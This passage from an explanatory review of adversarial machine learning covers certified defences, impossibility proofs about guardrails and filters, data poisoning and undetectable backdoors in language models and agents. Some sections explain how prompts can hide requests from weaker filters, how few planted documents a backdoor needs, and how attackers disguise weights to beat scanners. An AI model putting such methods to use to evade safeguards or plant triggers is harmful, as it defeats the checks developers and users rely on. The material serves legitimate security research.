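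Carlini and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 per cent of the course exercises but only 13 per cent of the research defences. Claude Opus 4 broke 79 per cent of the exercises and 30 per cent of the research defences, and the strongest combination of agents broke 87 and 37 per cent. Good results on the tidy exercises were therefore a poor guide to performance on real research code. The models might have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, but in earlier tests, giving an agent the attack paper did not significantly improve its results. Both models are more than a year old, so newer agents can probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new attack algorithms that beat existing ones against protected language models.

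### Whether real attackers need tiny changes

Justin Gilmer and colleagues in 2018, and Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues in 2022, objected that this research concentrates on changes too small to notice, which real attackers seldom need. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can take the sign down. A fraudster can visibly blur a logo in a phishing email, as long as the victim still trusts the message. Dalvi and colleagues had been more realistic on this point, because their spammer stopped changing a message when the changes were no longer worthwhile, however noticeable they were.

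The objection is convincing for a company deciding how to protect a mail filter. A filter that withstands changes of 3 per cent to every pixel may still miss a cropped logo, and that resistance takes extra computing power and reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

Researchers mostly use the benchmark to find out whether anyone knows how to make a model robust at all. A narrow limit on changes to the image helps because a program can check whether a change is permitted and whether the model gets the image wrong. Researchers therefore rarely dispute whether an attack succeeded, except over images whose labels no longer fit. A poor score is also informative, because a defence that fails against small changes must also fail against an attacker who may make small or large ones. A defence that withstands small changes may still fail against large ones, so a good score is little evidence of security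 in use. After more than a decade of work, the best model still fails on about a quarter of the benchmark's tiny images, which come from ten classes.

Weak tests can also make defences look stronger than they are where attackers can write whatever they like. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that none of 12 defences for language models withstood strong adaptive attacks, although many had looked strong against the weaker or static attacks in their original tests.

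## What can be proved about defences and their limits

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, which passing tests cannot show. Researchers have also tried to prove that no defence of a certain kind can work. Both kinds of theorem hold only under their assumptions, which are often narrower than the headline claims suggest.

### Drowning out small changes with noise

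Randomised smoothing gives an existing image classifier a certificate of robustness to small changes in an image. A program makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs them through the classifier and returns the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the changes it guards against, so a small change to the image can alter only a limited share of the answers.

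Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winning answer stays the same for every change shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

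The proof is based on the worst classifier that fits the measured probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and an attacker moves the image by δ, which moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Of all the classifiers that are right on a share pA of the original cloud, the one whose accuracy falls most has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move it is right on a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which equals R when pB is 1 − pA. Every other classifier that fits the probabilities does at least as well, so the proof requires no knowledge of what happens inside the network.

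With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is about 1.16. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1, the certificate covers changing any single value from 0 to 1. But if the change is spread evenly across the image, the certificate covers a change of only 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, in each value. That is less than one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale, whereas the attacks used to train and test CIFAR-10 models moved each value by up to eight steps.

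Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1 per cent risk of issuing a false certificate. This took 110 seconds for each photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. A prediction without a certified radius needed 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds. However, the program abstains when the vote is close, and an attacker may be able to force it to abstain often.

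| Certified radius | Correct and certified | Correct on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These ImageNet results are from 2019 and use the best noise level for each radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that later researchers certified larger changes by combining smoothing with adversarial training. Others have worked on limits of different shapes.

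Even with a better score, a defence's certificate would cover only changes within its limit. Rotating a photograph slightly can exceed that limit because it can alter thousands of pixel values by large amounts, although a person barely notices. A sensible limit is even harder to define for text, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

The classifiers certified to withstand the largest changes also made the most mistakes on ordinary photographs. Cohen and colleagues compare this with a finding by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues that adversarially trained networks with higher accuracy under attack tend to be less accurate when not under attack. Tsipras's group argued that this trade-off can be unavoidable, and proved that it is for an artificial classification problem.

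A made-up example shows why a classifier may have to give up some accuracy to withstand attack. Suppose it has one strong clue, which is either +1 or −1 and points to the right answer 90 per cent of the time. It also has 10,000 weak clues, each of which is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.03 towards the right answer. The sum of the weak clues averages 300 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 100, so it is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 makes the sum average 300 in the wrong direction, so it is wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue withstands the attack but is right only 90 per cent of the time. Better training can't remove this trade-off, because the attacker can reverse the weak clues that raise accuracy above 90 per cent.

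Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that defending a classifier need not make it less accurate on real pictures. In several standard collections, they found that images of different classes were more than twice as far apart as the largest change the attacker could make. An altered picture of a cat therefore could not also be an altered picture of a dog, so some classifier could label all these images correctly despite any permitted change. On this view, the lost accuracy comes from current training methods.

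The two results are compatible, since one concerns an artificial problem and the other concerns particular photographs. But Yang's argument shows only that a suitable classifier exists, not how to learn it from a limited number of examples. It also provides little evidence about images outside the collections studied. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some permitted changes alter a picture so much that its label no longer fits, so a classifier that withstood all of them would sometimes give an answer that people consider wrong. Companies that use current methods still lose some accuracy, whether or not that loss is unavoidable in principle.

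### Separate models that vote

Voting can also protect against data poisoning. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and returns the answer that gets the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each item to a part using only the item's own content, so an attacker who adds new items can't change where the others go.

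Suppose 250 models classify a road sign. If 170 vote for "stop", 60 vote for "speed limit" and the rest choose other signs, "stop" leads by 110 votes. A poisoned item added to the data affects only one model, and at worst switches its vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead by two. The result therefore survives 55 poisoned items, or 54 if the rule for ties favours "speed limit". Altering an existing item counts as removing one and adding another, which may affect two models, so the guarantee covers only 27 altered items.

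The proof holds whatever the poisoned data looks like. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the proof also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not have worked without the poisoned data.

The drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. This did little harm on a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, which are easy to tell apart. With 1,200 models, Levine and Feizi classified 95.85 per cent of test images correctly. For half of the test images, the answer was correct and guaranteed not to change if up to 448 training items were added or removed. On CIFAR-10, 50 models reached only 70.16 per cent accuracy, and the corresponding guarantee covered nine items out of 50,000. Increasing the number of models to 250 reduced accuracy to 55.65 per cent and the guarantee to five items, because the models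 were too inaccurate to agree by large majorities.

The results improve greatly if the attacker can change only the labels. Each model can then learn from all the images, ignoring their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, 250 such models reached 90.33 per cent accuracy, with a guarantee against 124 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the guarantees by letting each training item contribute to several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned items in a training set of N. If that is true, partitioning the training data is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the individual models learn from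 as few examples as possible.

A company could use this method for its mail filter, which chooses between a few classes. It is much less suitable for the language model behind the assistant, because each of 250 language models would be trained on less than half a per cent of the text, and their free-form answers would seldom match closely enough to count as votes. Someone who buys expired web domains may also control far more pages than such a certificate would cover.

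### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Guardrails are the rules, filters and monitors that decide which prompts an AI system will process. Apostol Vassilev, lead author of the NIST taxonomy, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no set of guardrails can be complete. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, the proof shows that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past it. Vassilev's article appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2026.

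The argument builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that no consistent, finite set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's later version, which concerns the shortest program that prints a given text. A very short program can print the letter "a" a million times, but most random-looking texts can't be printed by a program much shorter than the text itself.

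Vassilev first shows that a policy blocks infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless words. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one text, so there are blocked prompts that no such program prints. Suppose a checker could verify a proof that a particular prompt is one of these. Someone could then write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and then prints the prompt. The program would need about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large n it would be far shorter than n bits. But no program that short can print the prompt if the proof is correct, so for large n the checker can never verify such a proof.

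Vassilev's proof establishes a limit on what a checker can prove about the length of programs. It does not show that the checker fails to recognise a harmful prompt, and the policy already blocks the prompt used in the proof. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but nothing in the proof supports that conclusion.

A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a counterexample to the theorem. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, yet nothing gets past it. Such a guardrail would be useless, but the theorem does not require usefulness. Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has a further flaw. In one of its two cases, the statement that the checker cannot prove is false, so a correct checker should not prove it.

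The analogy with Gödel therefore doesn't prove the conclusion, though it may still be true of useful systems. Vassilev also argues informally that a finite set of rules cannot cover the endless ways to disguise a request in language. This is plausible but not a proof, because a single rule can cover infinitely many prompts. The repeated failure of published defences under adaptive attack is stronger evidence for the conclusion.

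Even a valid proof that a bypass exists would not show how hard it is to find. Every password-protected account has a string that opens it, but if the password is 12 random lower-case letters, an attacker who makes 1,000 guesses a second needs about three million years to try every combination. Jailbreaks are often much easier to find because attackers can learn from failed attempts, but only testing can show how much easier. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof gives attackers no method, and advises defenders to keep looking for new attacks and updating their guardrails, which is sensible with or without the theorem. The goal, in a remark that Help Net Security quotes, is that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

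### Judging text by its meaning

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue against relying on filters that judge content by its meaning. One of their arguments concerns programs that a chatbot writes. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A malware filter must therefore miss some malicious programs or reject some harmless ones. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and does not strictly apply to real computers. The theorem also doesn't rule out a cautious filter that rejects every program it can't verify, including many harmless ones.

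Another argument does apply to answers of limited length. Suppose a user asks a model to put its answer into a secret code. Glukhov and colleagues reason that if the original answer is forbidden, the coded version should be too, because the user can decode it. But for any forbidden text and any innocent-looking text, there is a code that turns the first into the second. A filter that sees only the answer and does not know the code must then forbid everything or allow everything.

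The reasoning is valid, but it requires the filter to block an answer merely because some user might hold a code that makes it harmful. It also assumes that the model can follow any encoding instruction. In practice the user must explain the code to the model, and a filter that reads the whole conversation may see the explanation. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover such filters.

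The most practically important argument concerns harmful tasks split into harmless parts. A user might request several ordinary pieces of code in separate conversations and combine them into ransomware. Each piece has legitimate uses, so a filter that examines one conversation at a time has no good basis for blocking it. However, the attacker must know how to divide the task and assemble the results, which limits how much the model contributes. In the extreme case, a user could assemble any forbidden text from letters supplied by a model, but would learn nothing from it because they must already know the order of the letters. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the danger has to be judged case by case.

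One exception is a system that accepts only requests from a list its owner has approved and returns only outputs the owner has checked. The owner could in principle examine every combination, but there may be too many to check, and the model would become little more than a look-up table. For other systems, Glukhov and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures such as access controls and monitoring of users. Monitoring may reveal a task split into several requests if they all come from one account, but an attacker can spread them over several accounts or several companies' models.

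### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Safeguard classifiers are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because large ones would be slow and expensive. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in size can make a classifier fail. The proof requires the classifier to accept nearly all prompts from some varied source of innocent ones, since it could otherwise succeed by blocking everything.

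Their proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. In the best-known design, the maker multiplies two large prime numbers to get n and chooses a random number r. Solving the puzzle means squaring r, keeping the remainder after division by n, and repeating this t times. The maker can take a shortcut because they know the primes. Cryptographers believe that everyone else must do the squarings one after another, so extra computers do not help. A model with time for t steps can therefore read a message that stays hidden from a filter with less time.

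A filter might flag a visible puzzle, so in the proof the attacker hides it in the choice of words. Programs that generate text use random numbers to choose each word. The attacker's program uses the puzzle in place of those numbers, and the resulting prompt looks like an innocent one. The model in the theorem recovers the puzzle from the words, solves it and carries out the hidden request. A fast filter that could pick out these prompts could also distinguish the puzzle from random numbers, which the cryptographic assumption rules out.

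Unlike Vassilev's theorem, this one addresses how much work an attack takes, since producing such a prompt is only slightly harder than producing an innocent one. But it shows only that *some* model is impossible to protect in this way, and the researchers designed that model to look for hidden puzzles. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the result. In the version published a year later, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) respond that an outside body may have to filter a model without seeing inside it. A method meant to work for every model fails if there is a single exception. This is a good argument against promising a universal filter, but a developer needs to protect only its own model and can examine how that model works.

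A filter on answers could still stop the attack if the hidden request produces an openly harmful reply, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that filtering answers is easy when the harm is easy to recognise. Their second theorem about such filters concerns answers whose harm no efficient program can recognise, such as a business plan whose damage appears only later. It holds even when the filter is more powerful than the model.

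Their experiments give the theory some practical support. They sent 1,097 known jailbreak prompts to two small filters. Llama Guard missed 34 per cent and ShieldGemma missed 79 per cent. When the researchers disguised the prompts with simple encodings, Llama Guard missed between 66 and 88 per cent. The encodings made less difference to ShieldGemma, which already missed most prompts and now missed between 78 and 92 per cent. These figures count prompts that passed the filter, whether or not a model then decoded and obeyed them. For a leading commercial model, the researchers give only two examples. A developer could train a filter to read simple encodings, which are far weaker than time-lock puzzles.

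The theorem does support giving the filter more computation or using information from inside the model, for instance by attaching a detector to its internal calculations. Neither approach is guaranteed to work, but the proof about weak external filters does not rule them out.

### Backdoors that no test can find

A company that pays someone else to train a model may want to test it for backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that buys a classifier to decide on loans. A dishonest supplier could add a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, then sell this service to applicants.

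Their most general construction uses digital signatures, which only someone with a secret key can produce but a program can check. The supplier adds a hidden signature check to an ordinary classifier. If the fine details of an application contain a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the supplier wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. As long as nobody can forge signatures, a bank that can only send in applications has no practical way to find one on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The construction works for any classifier, but the proof does not cover a bank that inspects the parameters.

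Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can hide a backdoor in two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, even from someone with full access to the model's parameters and training data. Training these models begins with random numbers. The supplier replaces them with numbers that look random but contain the backdoor, then follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Under standard assumptions about hard mathematical problems, no efficient test can tell the result from an honestly trained model. Both kinds are much simpler than a modern language model, so the proof leaves open whether someone could hide a backdoor equally well in the model behind an email assistant.

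These results also limit what anyone can certify about a finished model. A supplier could deliver a classifier that seems perfectly robust although every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one. Randomised smoothing avoids this obstacle by building a new classifier around the old one, with a proof that holds whoever trained the original. Goldwasser and colleagues show that added noise can disable a backdoor if the buyer knows how large a change activates it. A supplier who expects the noise can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and adding enough noise to disable that backdoor may make the classifier useless.

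The buyer could instead demand proof that the supplier trained the model correctly, including the choice of random numbers. This would add a lot of computation, and it works only if the buyer can specify the whole procedure in advance. A little extra training may not remove a backdoor, because the signature backdoors can survive it.

All these backdoors require control over the training process. Someone who can only plant documents in the training data has less power, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that a defender could usually detect backdoors inserted that way.

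## Experiments on poisoned training data and retrained models

Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that a defender could usually detect a backdoor planted through the training data alone. Later experiments suggest that planting one takes few documents and little money, and that detectors work best against attackers who have not prepared for them.

Early poisoning experiments tried simply to make models less accurate. In 2012 Battista Biggio and colleagues used gradients to find the extra training example that would do the most harm to a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, that told handwritten digits apart. Adding one such example noticeably raised its error rate, but anyone who tested the classifier afterwards could see that it had got worse.

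BadNets, which Tianyu Gu and colleagues published in 2017, described an attack that was much harder to notice. They trained a network on pictures of American road signs, including some stop signs that had a small sticker on them and were labelled as speed-limit signs. The network read ordinary signs correctly but mistook stop signs with the sticker for speed-limit signs, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have found nothing wrong. The backdoor survived when the researchers retrained the network to read Swedish signs, and the sticker still lowered its accuracy by 25 per cent on average.

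### How a trigger takes hold

A simplified version of the office mail filter shows why ordinary performance survives. Suppose the filter gives each message the score w·x + v·t. Here x stands for the message's ordinary features and w for the weights on them. The value t is 1 if the message contains a certain odd phrase and 0 if it doesn't, and v is the weight on that phrase. The filter turns the score into a probability p that the message is phishing. The right answer y is 1 for phishing and 0 for harmless mail. With the usual loss for such a filter, each training example changes v by

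η(y − p)t

where η is a small step size.

An ordinary message has t = 0, so it leaves v unchanged, no matter how many such messages the filter trains on. The attacker plants phishing emails that contain the phrase and carry the label "harmless". For these, t is 1 and y is 0, so each one lowers v by ηp. After enough of them, the phrase outweighs every sign of phishing in a message. The planted emails also shift the ordinary weights slightly in the wrong direction, but the far more numerous correctly labelled phishing emails correct this. The filter scores as well as before on ordinary mail but lets through any phishing email containing the phrase.

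The number of planted emails matters in this filter, not their share of the data. In a neural network, however, the trigger and ordinary text share parameters, and training on clean text can slowly disturb what the network learned from the planted examples. Only experiments could show how far the filter's dependence on number alone holds for a language model.

### Buying a place in the training data

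Most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do this and estimated how much the attack would cost.

LAION-400M lists the web addresses and captions of about 400 million images. Some of the domains hosting the images have expired and are for sale. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01 per cent of the images, or about 40,000. To check that people still downloaded such lists, they bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a private copy of the dataset in which they had altered 1,000 images, 0.00025 per cent of the total.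 The model misclassified a picture of their choice in 60 per cent of trials.

Their other attack targeted the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that developers use as training data. The program that takes a snapshot visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a malicious edit shortly before it arrives. Even if editors remove the edit within minutes, it stays in the snapshot. The researchers estimated from 18 months of edit records that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5 per cent of English articles. Wikipedia would probably block an account that edited on that scale, so a mass attack would reach fewer articles, but an attacker may need only a few hundred.

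### The experiment with 250 documents

Until 2025, it was unclear how many pages an attacker needed to plant. Earlier experiments gave the attacker a fixed share of the training text, often 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1 per cent is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length planted in the next experiment.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They tested each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents, scattered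 at random, and ran each test three times, training 72 models in all.

The backdoor was deliberately harmless. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. This behaviour suits an experiment because researchers can measure it straight after pre-training, before the model is trained to follow instructions. They used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

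With 100 documents the attack did not work. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200.

| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The 250 planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000, or about one in every 620,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

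If an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, a developer who collected 20 times as much text would make the attack 20 times as laborious. If the attack needs only a fixed number of documents, the attacker's work stays the same as the dataset grows, while the developer gathers text from more places where someone could plant poisoned documents. An attacker who expects a filter to remove 90 per cent of them can compensate by planting 2,500, which leaves 250.

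Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller tests. They taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when it encountered a trigger. Planted examples made up between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the data, and success depended on how many of them the model had been trained on. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a chatbot answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

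The study does not show that 250 web pages could make a commercial chatbot steal files. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, so they did not test whether a developer's filters would have removed them. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading models, and that their pre-trained models did not go through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

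### From gibberish to commands

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on whether backdoors from pre-training survive fine-tuning. Researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of a model's pre-training data with one of four aims. The effects survived fine-tuning to a measurable degree when the aim was to make the model produce gibberish, spread a false belief or reveal its instructions. They survived less well when the aim was to make it answer harmful requests.

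Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied poisoning in agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, and then trained them on entirely clean data to use a computer's command line. When the trigger appeared, the finished agent was meant to issue a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice.

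One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. Another was ordinary text that a victim's own request might contain. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any of them produced the command. With the ordinary text, the largest model issued the command for 92.7 per cent of requests, against 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. With the rare string, the largest model issued it for only 10.5 per cent. This way of counting can make rare behaviour look common, since a command that appeared at random once in 300 attempts would score about 10 per cent. On harmless requests without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

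The wording of the planted documents mattered a great deal. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, while others stated the rule in passing, as if it were a fact about how some system worked. The conversations achieved 3.2 per cent and the plain statements 92.7 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of response more easily than a belief. The plain statements are also harder to filter out because they look more like ordinary documentation.

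These results support only part of the earlier finding. The poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent was 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. When the researchers cut the planted material to 2,500 short documents, roughly as much text as in those 250, the rare string worked on 1.4 per cent of requests. They ran that test only once and did not try the ordinary trigger at the lower rate. Making a model take a dangerous action probably requires far more planted text than making it produce gibberish, at least in models this small. But success rose with model size in every comparison, and nobody has published the same experiment on a model of commercial size.

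Attackers may also be able to poison training data through routes other than expired domains and Wikipedia. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in one modern collection, while most of the rest come from general web crawls. It examines whether text that outsiders add to other people's sites survives the filters developers use to remove poor-quality pages. Hu and colleagues cite it as showing that planted content can get through a realistic collection process.

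### Records and hashes

Developers can first guard against poisoning before training, by recording where each item came from and checking that it has not changed. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten datasets, six gained cryptographic hashes of their images, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. Checking the hashes completely stops the expired-domain attack.

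Discarding images that don't match their original hashes also throws away a lot of good data. In one collection of 3.3 million images from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A looser fingerprint that ignores small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can alter a malicious image until it matches.

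The researchers proposed visiting Wikipedia articles in random order over 24 hours. Since editors take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, this would protect roughly 90 per cent of articles from a badly timed edit. Holding each snapshot back for a day and then applying trusted editors' corrections would catch more. But both measures depend on someone noticing the edit, and an attacker can pick a neglected article or make changes that look correct.

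Governments have since adopted much of this advice. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*. The guidance advises organisations to track where their data came from, verify it with hashes and authenticate later changes with digital signatures. These measures suit a company that fine-tunes an email assistant on its own records, because it knows who is supposed to have written them. They do less for text from the open web, because the company doesn't know most of the people who wrote it.

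### Filtering the data

Filters check the content of training examples for signs of poisoning. Many convert each example into a list of numbers, then discard examples that lie far from the rest or whose parts do not match, such as an image and a caption that does not describe it.

A filter that looks for unusual training examples can work very well against one attack and fail against another. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for pairs of images and captions. When one attack poisoned 20 per cent of the data, the filter removed every planted example and hardly anything else, and the attack success rate fell from 99.2 to 4 per cent. When a different attack poisoned the same share, the filter found only 3.4 per cent of the planted examples, and the attack success rate remained at 90.35 per cent. The filter had caught every example planted by this second attack when they made up 10 per cent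 of the data. Such a filter may struggle once a fifth of the data is unusual in the same way.

Rare, well-written poison is also hard to filter out. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 planted examples into 5,040 ordinary ones and tried several filters, including a language model that reviewed each example. Most filters found none of the planted examples. The best reached an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean finding every planted example without a false alarm. The planted examples were harmless in content and stayed on topic, so the filters had little to detect. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) gave some of its defenders a full description of the attack, including its target and the model that had produced the poison, and reports that the poisoning could still survive their filtering.

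Fine-tuning a model on a suspicious dataset can fail to reveal that the data is poisoned. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for requests from a user with one particular name. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists for other users, which contained neither German nor the name. With this data added, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a request mentioned the name, and never otherwise.

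The formula for the mail filter helps explain this. If every training example contains the trigger, t is always 1, and training cannot separate the trigger's effect from the task's. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training then mostly links the planted behaviour to the task, so nothing unusual happens when someone asks the model about a different subject. When the data also includes clean examples of the same task, the task can no longer account for the behaviour, so training links it to the trigger. They found the same effect in a small image classifier, where clean examples raised the success rate of a planted trigger from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent.

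These were fine-tuning experiments on fairly small models, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data. Still, a company might well train a trial model on a contractor's data before accepting it, and a clean result would not show what the data will do once the company mixes it with its own data. The voting defences with proofs work without recognising poisoned data, but they do not suit language models.

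### Scanning the finished model

A company that downloads a model usually cannot inspect the data it was trained on, so it has to look for backdoors in the model itself. Testing every possible trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences, and the model may react to only one of them. Scanners therefore look for traces a backdoor leaves.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that analyses differences in a model's parameters, searches for triggers, and checks the model's internal activity and outputs. The scanner correctly labelled four of five models with backdoors. It rated the fifth "suspicious", but it gave all 17 clean models the same rating, so the rating did not distinguish the fifth model from the clean ones.

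A scanner can also check a model's weights for a backdoor without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that ranks every token in the vocabulary by the traces it has left in the weights. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The result is more convincing because the researchers fixed the method before they built these test cases, but the two models they used were tiny by current standards.

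They then tested an attacker who knew which parts of the model the scanner examined and arranged the weights to mislead it. The scanner found none of the 16 triggers. In the eight models where the attacker had used random noise as the disguise, the backdoor still worked every time, so evading the scanner did not make it less reliable. A better scanner might find the traces of the trigger that remained in some of the models, but an attacker could then adapt to that scanner too. As with defences for image classifiers, a perfect score against unprepared attackers did not predict the result against one who had adapted. The provably undetectable backdoors would defeat any such scanner, though an attacker must control the training process to plant them.

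### Training the backdoor away

A developer who suspects a backdoor but cannot find it can train the model further on clean data and hope to overwrite it. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a case where this worked. Poisoning 2 per cent of the fine-tuning data produced a backdoor with an attack success rate above 90 per cent. Clean training on people's preferences between pairs of answers then disabled it. Harm scores from a separate model no longer distinguished answers given with the trigger from those given without it.

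In the agent experiment, clean preference training barely reduced the attack's success rate, from 92.0 per cent of requests to 91.3 per cent. After a further round of training, which rewarded the agent for completing tasks, the rate was 92.7 per cent. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had similarly reported in 2024 that backdoors they planted during fine-tuning outlasted safety training and even adversarial training. Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps, at a speed that varied with how they had planted it.

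The mail filter suggests why results differ so much. Clean training directly changes the weight on the trigger only if the trigger appears in the clean examples, and the defender can't deliberately include a trigger they don't know. Otherwise the backdoor fades only as a side effect of other changes, which may be large or small. Preference training about harmful answers may weaken a backdoor that produces harmful answers but not one that issues a command. Nobody yet knows how much clean training would be enough to remove an unknown backdoor. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider checking each command before it runs more practical, and this works whatever the trigger is.

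### How little retraining removes refusals

The attacks described so far corrupt a model that someone else trains. An attacker with an open-weight model can instead retrain it directly to remove its safeguards.

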